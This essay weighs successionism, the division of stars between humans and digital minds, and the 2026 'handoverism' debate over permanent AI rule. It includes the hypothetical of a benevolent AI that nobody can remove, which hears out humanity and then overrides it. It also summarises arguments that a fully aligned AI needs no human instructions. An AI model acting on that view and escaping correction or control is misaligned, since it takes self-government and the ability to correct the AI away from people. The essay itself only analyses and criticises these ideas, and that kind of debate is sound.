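The comparison with parenthood supports creating some conscious AIs, caring for them, and being proud if they surpass us. It assumes that these AIs, unlike a library, would have lives of their own, and that people who never chose to create them could carry on with their lives. It doesn't support ending humanity, since parents who welcome a new child don't have to give up the children they already have.

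Self-sacrifice is a better model for people who want children but choose to go without them for the sake of successors. It suggests that this choice is permissible, and that others might admire them for it, if they decide freely and their successors really would live well. It doesn't suggest that they are obliged to make this choice, and it gives them no authority to decide for the other 80 million.

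## How much of the galaxy humans need

Arguments for replacement usually assume that humans must disappear for their successors to do as well as possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI that tries to maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. It might convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and people would die because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. As Häggström (2014) recounts in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom then suggested letting the AI have all of the accessible universe except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". The AI would still use a hundred billion other galaxies to maximise pleasure, while humans and animals could thrive in this one for billions of years.

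Bostrom hopes that some of the preserve's inhabitants would become posthuman, so it isn't only for *Homo sapiens*. But it would let humanity continue in a mostly non-human future. Whether that is a good arrangement depends on how much each side would lose by sharing.

### More well-being from the same energy

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term is a less pejorative name for Nozick's utility monster. They assume that suitably built machines could be conscious, and give several reasons to expect super-beneficiaries.

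Digital minds would probably need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. A digital mind could also run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, which could run a second mind instead, so the extra speed adds less total experience than it seems to.

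Designers might also create stronger pleasures than humans can feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, but no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Designers could make the best experiences as good as the worst ones are bad. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could provide it with even fewer resources by building a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would deny that satisfying such an odd wish adds to well-being, but digital minds could also have friendships and achievements.

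*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not distinguishing a single mind that outweighs a human from many minds that outweigh a human collectively. The difference could matter in a rescue, where people may care how much each individual stands to lose. It matters less for dividing stars, because in both cases a star would produce more well-being if it supported digital minds rather than humans.

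### Dividing the stars

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human perspective, as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the economy so rich that even a tiny share would be a fortune.

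The two percentages can both be high because humans and machines would benefit from extra resources in different ways. Suppose there are 10,000 star systems to divide. Humans gain a lot from the first and less from each one after that, so with *n* systems the human future is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 0.1). Machines get the remaining systems, and each supports as many good lives as the last, so their future is worth 100 × (10,000 − *n*)/10,000.

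| Systems for humans | Value of the human future | Value of the machine future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90.9 | 99.99 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 99 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100 | 0 |

The first system gives humans 90.9 points and takes a hundredth of a point from the machines. Someone who weighted the two scales equally would leave humans about 32 systems, and both futures would score 99.7. If the two sides fought and the winner took everything, humans would do better to settle for one system unless they had more than a 91% chance of winning, and the machines would do better to give up one system unless they had more than a 99.99% chance.

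These results assume that a small share of the galaxy gives humans nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes people who would not fit this assumption. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect coins, or want a bigger galactic art installation than a rival has. For the collector, one system out of 10,000 is worth 0.01 instead of 90.9, so giving humans a small share would not satisfy both sides.

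Most people's wishes are more modest, and even a small share of the stars is enormous. A ten-thousandth of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars is 25 million. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output alone is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### What would be enough

For someone who shares Frick's view that humanity has final value, humans need enough of the galaxy for humanity to survive and flourish. The number of people matters only if it is too small or too large for that. One planet has been enough so far, but the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so humanity would eventually need another home to last indefinitely. A few star systems might be enough. Even Shiller's token communities could be enough if they flourished and lasted.

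A believer in the total view wants resources to go wherever they produce the most well-being. On the energy figures above, the energy used by a settlement of ten billion humans could support 1.2 trillion digital minds. The believer could still accept a human reserve to avoid a war, or as insurance in case the machines turned out to feel nothing. But if they were certain that the machines could feel, and could get what they wanted without a war, they would have no reason to leave humans more than humans' rights required.

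People who are loyal to humans because they are human will care most about security. A family in a cottage it owns may be better off than one in a mansion whose landlord can evict it tomorrow. They may also want room for more people, since those who love their children usually hope for grandchildren. But no reserve the machines granted could be large enough for unlimited growth, so the people in it would eventually have to limit their numbers. If each star could support ten billion people and travel between stars were instant, a population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would fill the Milky Way in about 2,600 years.

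### Distance and speed

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how many galaxies a spacecraft launched from here could ever reach. The number is limited because the universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Time to the nearest star | Time to cross the Milky Way | Galaxies within reach |
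|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.5 years | 200,000 years | 116 million |
| 80% | 5.3 years | 125,000 years | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.3 years | 101,000 years | 4.1 billion |

The travel times leave out speeding up and slowing down. The last column counts only bright galaxies, of which the observable universe has about 170 billion. Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion is closer to the number we can see than to the number anyone could visit. The Milky Way would be about one in four billion of the bright galaxies the fastest probes could reach, so setting it aside would still give up only a very small share.

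Machines could use the other galaxies much more easily than people could. Armstrong and Sandberg think a self-copying machine might weigh only 30 grams. On arrival it would land on an asteroid, collect sunlight and build whatever it needed. A ship full of people would weigh thousands of tonnes. Weight matters because a craft has to carry the fuel to stop. To brake from half the speed of light with a fission rocket, a 30-gram payload would need a launch mass of 31 tonnes. At the same ratio, a crewed ship of 5,000 tonnes would need a launch mass of about five billion tonnes.

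Even at 99% of light speed, where time on board runs about seven times slower, crossing the galaxy would take the crew some 14,000 years. People would weigh far less if they travelled as data. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could in theory store the brain connections of everyone in Britain. But that helps only those who believe a person survives uploading.

Humans with bodies would probably leave most of the universe unused for a very long time. That makes it easier to agree that humans should have the nearby stars and machines should have the distant galaxies. The machines would still have to pass through the human reserve to reach those galaxies, and might need launch sites beyond the reserve's dustiest regions.

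### Small fractions and large numbers

Häggström objects that the preserve is much harder to justify than Bostrom suggests. If Bostrom had to make the final choice between turning everything into hedonium and sparing the Milky Way, the other galaxies would become hedonium either way, so what happens there can't excuse his choice. By sparing the Milky Way, he might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to defending a murder by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. Yet Häggström admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

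This is a serious objection for anyone who accepts the total view and can decide alone. A smaller reserve wouldn't answer it, because on Häggström's figures, if the beings were spread evenly among the stars, reserving even one star for humans would prevent about 4 × 10³³ happy lives. Bostrom earlier argued in *Astronomical Waste* that leaving the universe's resources unused is an extremely large moral loss, so he can't easily dismiss those lives.

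The fraction of the galaxy each side gets matters more when nobody can decide alone. Someone who holds the total view and has an even chance of getting everything or nothing should gladly accept 99.99% instead, however many lives the remaining 0.01% could have supported. People who doubt the total view can also reply that those alive now have a right to their homes, which is a good reason to spare the Earth but a weaker reason for humans to keep 250 billion stars that nobody has visited.

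### Keeping to the agreement

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds than to make sure that neither side later tramples the other. They point out that ordinary rules could ruin the humans. Suppose a government pays ten billion people a basic income of $20,000 each, and digital minds with an equal right to it copy themselves until the population reaches a trillion. The same budget would then provide $200 each, which might keep a digital mind running but wouldn't feed a human. If every copy could vote, the digital majority could also rewrite the laws that gave humans their share.

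To prevent this, a society would have to limit copying or give humans special protection. Limits on copying needn't be unfair to machines. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, and expect that human societies would restrict this too. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, although they recognise that designing minds to agree raises its own moral question. They compare the cost of the arrangement to what societies already spend on protecting disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

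Agreements are easier to break in space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation with solar collectors around the Sun could send small probes toward every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed, using about six hours of the Sun's output. That is little enough energy for a minority to do it alone. Even groups that didn't particularly want the galaxies might launch first for fear that others would. A launch would also be hard to undo. A radio message sent ten years after a probe left at 99% of light speed would take another 990 years to catch up. Any agreement about distant galaxies would therefore have to come before the first launches.

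Trade could help where the parties want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a deal much like Bostrom's, in which people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies. But it warns that threats could spoil such deals. If only one side cares about animals, the other could demand resources by threatening to mistreat them. A small group that held all the power might not need to make a deal.

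Trade is also harder when everyone wants as much as possible of their own favourite thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a possible solution. Suppose each of a million parties values its own project a thousand times as much as a shared one, such as creating happy people, which they all value. If they all pool their resources, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as it could produce alone, which is worth a thousand times more to it than its own project. But this works because there are so many parties. If humans and machines were two parties with equal resources, pooling would only double the amount of the shared good, and each would do better spending its resources on its own project.

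### One humanity or many

Suppose humans settle the whole Milky Way. A question sent from a settlement at one edge to a settlement at the other would take 100,000 years to arrive, and the answer would take as long to come back, so the two could exchange five questions and answers in a million years. Torres argues in Nautilus that settlers would develop into different species with their own languages, religions and governments, and would find it increasingly hard to understand one another.

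Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason to expect less divergence. If probes fly straight to their destinations instead of hopping from star to star, there may be only two launches between the original culture and its furthest colony, so evolution has few chances to favour the settlers most eager to keep moving. This is reassuring about machines that copy their instructions exactly, but human settlers would change after they landed, however few launches it took to get there. A million years is 40,000 generations at 25 years each.

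Biology alone might not divide them completely. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than half a million years ago, yet the two groups could still have children together when they met. Genetic engineering could separate people much faster, especially if they redesigned themselves for low gravity or a poisonous atmosphere.

If humanity continues through descent and shared history, each settlement could be a continuation of it, as two churches can both continue the one that split, even if the settlements had very little to do with each other. Frick's reason to preserve humanity would be satisfied if any of them flourished and kept a sense of where it came from. Loyalty is harder to extend to all of them, because someone who cares about humans as their own kind might feel closer to a machine they grew up with than to a distant cousin who breathes methane and has never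 heard of Earth.

A smaller reserve would make it easier for humans to remain one people. More than a thousand star systems lie within 50 light years of the Sun, and a message from Earth to any of them would get an answer within a century. Correspondence would be slow, but a library or a university could keep it up. Anyone who values a shared history may therefore have a reason to want less than a galaxy.

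### Does spreading out make humans safer?

The usual argument for settling space is that a disaster on one world would no longer kill everyone. Suppose each world has a 1% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it. Humanity would then have about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years on one world. With two worlds, the chance rises to 99% if their disasters are independent and survivors can resettle an empty world within the century. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly think that spreading across the galaxy would protect a civilisation from nearby supernovas and gamma-ray bursts.

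The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would create worse dangers than it removed. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he predicts a "solar archipelago" of separate worlds, with several intelligent species and very advanced technology, in which the Earth would be at a disadvantage. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) warns that people who can move asteroids for mining could also turn them into "planetoid bombs", millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons combined. The worlds would have no common government to keep the peace, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* reports that he expects attack to be much easier than defence.

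His argument works if the new dangers threaten every world at once. In the two-world example, adding a 2% chance per century of a war that destroys both worlds lowers the chance of lasting ten thousand years to about 13%, which is less than if everyone had stayed on one world. Settlement helps in this example only if the added risk is below about 1% per century, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether it would be.

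Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, doubts that anyone can predict such a war with Deudney's confidence. An asteroid is hard to aim as a weapon, and the technology for pushing one toward the Earth could also push it away. Milligan thinks humanity might face a dangerous period it has to get through rather than a permanent threat. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* also defends settlement and questions whether Deudney can apply a theory about states competing for territory on Earth to colonies in space.

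Greater distance would make asteroids useless as weapons, but a fast probe would still be a weapon if it didn't slow down. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's five-kilogram probes, travelling at 99% of light speed, carries as much energy as about 650 million tonnes of TNT, roughly thirteen times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

Deudney wants people to put off large-scale settlement for at least several centuries, though not necessarily forever. On the total view, every year of delay loses an extremely large amount of value, but Bostrom's argument that safety matters more than speed would still favour delay if waiting made humanity more likely to settle space eventually. But waiting is safe only if others wait too, and machines that could settle the galaxy sooner might not wait. Spreading over a thousand star systems could let humanity survive a supernova, but it would do little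 to protect people from a hostile machine civilisation, which could send a probe to every system.

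## Human survival without human control

Suppose humans have a secure home and live long, healthy lives, but an AI decides the direction of the world as a whole. On the total view, this handover could be close to ideal, because all that matters is how well everyone lives. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can at least be glad that it still exists. Many people dislike the prospect anyway, and in late 2026 they began arguing about it publicly under the name "handoverism".

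The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of the idea in an October 2026 essay, "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism because handoverists still put human interests first. They think putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests.

### Government as a service

This argument treats government as a service. People want courts, vaccines and peace, and may care more about getting them than about who supplies them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes similar reasoning at the AI company Anthropic. According to this reasoning, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing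 that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

People often hand over decisions to experts. A patient lets the surgeon choose where to cut, but the patient decides whether to have the operation and can find another surgeon. A government that nobody can dismiss is different, so it matters a good deal what kind of handover Alexander has in mind.

He distinguishes five, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Some of the names come from politics. A night-watchman state does little except protect people from violence, theft and fraud, so a night-watchman AI would presumably leave most decisions to humans. Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew governments that it thought had betrayed it, so a Kemalist AI would presumably step in only when humans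 broke certain basic rules. A president or parliament does much more, but voters can keep the final say if they can remove it.

With "God" they would have no such power. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks this is the form Alexander favours. He would first want people to be convinced that the AI was fully aligned. After that, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity."

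One reason to give such an AI no further instructions is that it may not need them. If it is wiser than we are and wants what is good for us, our instructions will change what it does only where we disagree with it, and in those cases we are more likely to be wrong. A council that drew up rules for it in 1600 might have required it to punish heresy. If self-government turned out to be an important part of a good life, a benevolent AI could give it back to us.

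The argument depends almost entirely on the AI being fully aligned, and Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that full alignment is even possible, because every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to share. Zhou concludes that a permanent settlement between these wills would create permanent losers, "who are right to reject their own disempowerment".

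Human governments also face divided wills, and some handle them much better than others. But a party that loses an election can try again in four years. Zhou's argument therefore counts mainly against a handover that nobody can reverse, and less against President Claude, at least if the elections are real.

### Who agreed to this?

Teslo, a scientist and writer, opens her essay with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

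Even the happy versions trouble her because they offer so little. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that somebody else was steering. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or how people would remain useful to one another if AI did all the work. She also struggled to find a concrete account of how a handover would go. The most concrete was *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

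Her other complaint is that most of humanity has never consented. In a TIME essay, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) likewise warns that the world is nearing a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. Sovereignty is the authority to make the final decision. A sovereign people can leave interest rates to a central bank and murder trials to judges, and remain sovereign as long as it can change the law and take those powers back. By that standard, humans could hand over a great many decisions to machines and still be sovereign if they could undo the handover.

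Consent is harder to arrange for a permanent handover than for most large changes, because an AI that directs the whole world also directs it for the people who voted no. By comparison, people who choose to have no children leave others free to have them. Zhou, who was expecting a daughter, wanted it on record that "I do not consent". One could offer objectors a reserve with its own government, but the AI outside would still decide how long the reserve lasted.

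Even a unanimous vote wouldn't justify handing over human control permanently. If every adult alive in 2040 agreed to it, a woman born in 2100 would live under the arrangement without having had a vote. She would also live under a constitution she hadn't voted for, but people can amend constitutions. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that respect for a man's freedom doesn't require us to let him sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was our reason for leaving the choice to him. A vote to give up self-government permanently would likewise end the freedom that was our reason for respecting the vote.

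A handover that each generation could renew or cancel would avoid this problem, but only if people could still manage without the AI. After two centuries, perhaps no one would know how to run a power grid.

### Amodei's denial

Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and linked this view to the company's head, Dario Amodei. Amodei replied on X the same day, 25 November 2026. He called the suggestion "absurd", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that giving governance to AI was "a terrible idea", but that letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was different, and that his views on this were mixed.

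He also wrote that society should "never" trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This directly answers the idea of government as a service. Taken literally, "never" also commits him to more than the usual practical case against autocrats, which is that they tend to govern badly eventually.

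Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

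Mills collected several of those remarks, some more damaging than others. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will really want to turn decisions over to AI. That fits his distinction well enough, since automatic braking in a car isn't a form of governing. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. It describes a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered this as one possibility, and said the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

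Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The most embarrassing document is a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Mowshowitz doubts it received full corporate approval. Statements by other Anthropic leaders are evidence about the company, but much weaker evidence that Amodei is being insincere.

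Amodei's rivals reject handover in similar words. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea," and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we shouldn't be okay with it. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

It may also be hard to give AI tasks without letting it govern. Suppose a health ministry uses an AI to read scans, then to schedule operations, then to decide which hospitals need money. The minister still signs the budget, but she can no longer tell whether it is a good one. Each step automated a task, and nobody decided to hand over health policy. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within a couple of decades nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In that case voters could lose their say in government without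 choosing to give it up.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) extends the point about consent to the decision to build AI in the first place. He argues that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could make people obsolete, and that people wouldn't vote for it if they had the chance. If Amodei is right about how much AI will change, the steam engine, which nobody voted for either, is a poor precedent, and someone who would never trade self-determination for efficiency has to explain why companies should have been the ones to decide to build the technology.

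### The alternative of not building it

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks most of its opponents have no better plan. In his view, the other plans he has seen either involve something worse or are too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that is better than handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

Some forms of human control could be worse than giving up control. If one government or company had sole command of a superintelligence, a few people would have power over nearly everyone else. Gentler plans are hard to keep stable. Boaz Barak, for example, wants humans to stay in control with the help of trustworthy AIs. Mowshowitz praises his essay but points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" adds that handing control to AI is easy to oppose in principle, but organisations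 that hand over more keep doing better than those that don't.

Mowshowitz's argument is about which futures are available, so someone can accept it whatever value they place on self-government. A supporter of handover might agree that a world without superintelligence would be best but say, like the man Teslo met, that nobody can stop superintelligence now. If that is true, humanity already lacks some of the control that critics of handover want it to keep, because refusing to build superintelligence would be an unusually large act of self-government.

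It would also mean that people die of diseases a superintelligence might have cured, and they could reasonably ask what they were getting in return. The answer depends partly on how much self-government is worth and partly on how likely the alternative is to end in disaster.

### How many people want it

Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the companies. The figure doesn't come from a survey. Parekh describes views ranging from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to merely being resigned to one. Connor Williams cites the number as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it is good.

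Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has become too open to handing the future to AI, and he wants humanists to take the lead. He calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. That is plausible, but the polls Castro cites in reporting the dispute don't measure views on handover. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A person could share those concerns and still be content for an AI to run the country. A University of Southern California survey found broad support for more oversight of AI, which is closer to the question, but people can want stricter rules for companies without having a view on who should direct the future.

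Even a good poll would have to say which handover it meant. People might accept a night watchman and reject a god.

### A comfortable population

Imagine that an AI governs ten billion people on Earth. The people live to 150 in good health. They bring up children, write novels, and run football clubs and village councils. The AI decides how many people there will be, what happens beyond the Earth, and every important law. It is kind, and nobody can remove it. If all ten billion asked for a different future, it would listen carefully and then do what it thought best.

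In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. They stress that control depends on who has it and at what level. In the imagined world, a woman can decide to learn the cello and a village can decide to build a footbridge, but humanity can't decide to settle Mars. Chin and colleagues also cite Bales's distinction between *incapacitation*, in which AI undermines people's power to get what they want, and *disenfranchisement*, in which AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. By these definitions, people in the imagined world are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated.

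Someone who values humanity for the happy lives it contains will find almost nothing wrong here. It is less clear what Frick's account implies. The people remember their past and have all the capacities that he thinks make humanity valuable. One of those capacities, though, is responding to moral considerations. They can still be good neighbours and argue about justice as well as we can, but if they conclude that their society is unjust, humanity as a whole can't reform it unless the AI agrees.

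One way to test whether self-government matters for its own sake is to compare two histories in which the same things happen and everyone is equally happy. In one, people debate each large question and vote. In the other, the AI decides, and it happens to choose what they would have chosen. If self-government is only a means to good lives, the two histories are equally good. Anyone who prefers the first thinks that self-government has final value, or at least contributes to humanity's final value.

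One reason to prefer human control is that achievements belong to those who bring them about. A friend of Zhou's asked an AI to improve on the fastest known run of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which he had never tried to speedrun, and had a world record a couple of days later. The record is real, but not much of the achievement is his. Similarly, it would be wonderful if an AI ended war, but little of the achievement would be people's own. Zhou wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, not one in which something else solves all their problems.

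This reason has limits. Suppose the self-governing history had a million extra deaths every year from wars and badly handled epidemics. Amodei's "never" implies that people should accept this, but those who would die might prefer to be governed well. Many colonies chose independence without first checking whether they would govern better than the empire had, but empires had often treated them brutally, so their choice doesn't show that they would have rejected a truly kind ruler. It seems more reasonable to give self-government some final value and let a large enough loss of life outweigh it.

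A sceptic can object that humanity doesn't govern itself now. Nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and Chin and colleagues note that some writers think we can't lose control we never had. But today, unlike in the comfortable world, no one has the power to rule out change for ever. The campaign against the British slave trade began with a small group of people and took decades, and it succeeded because no one had that power. People may value this openness more than any collective decision about where humanity should go.

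The political philosopher Philip Pettit has a related idea of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people wouldn't be free if an AI gave them back their government as a favour and could withdraw it whenever it liked. They also wouldn't be free under a human dictator with obedient machines. They might be free in a democracy where humans and AIs both had votes, so this is an objection to handover but not necessarily to sharing power with AI.

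Someone who thinks self-government is only a means can still object to handing control to an AI permanently. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each century that the AI's idea of a good life goes badly wrong. Over ten thousand years, a population that could correct each mistake within a century would lose about half a century on average, compared with about 22 centuries if it could never correct them. But people can also ruin a working policy. If they did that for one century in every four, they would lose 25 centuries, and the AI would be the safer choice. The practical argument therefore depends on who would make the worse mistakes and whether anyone could correct them.

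Perhaps the comfortable population never wants to change anything. John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He is glad of the company and stays willingly, although he isn't free to leave. Some people will think he has lost nothing that matters, but that would be harder to believe if whoever locked the door had also made sure he would never want to leave.
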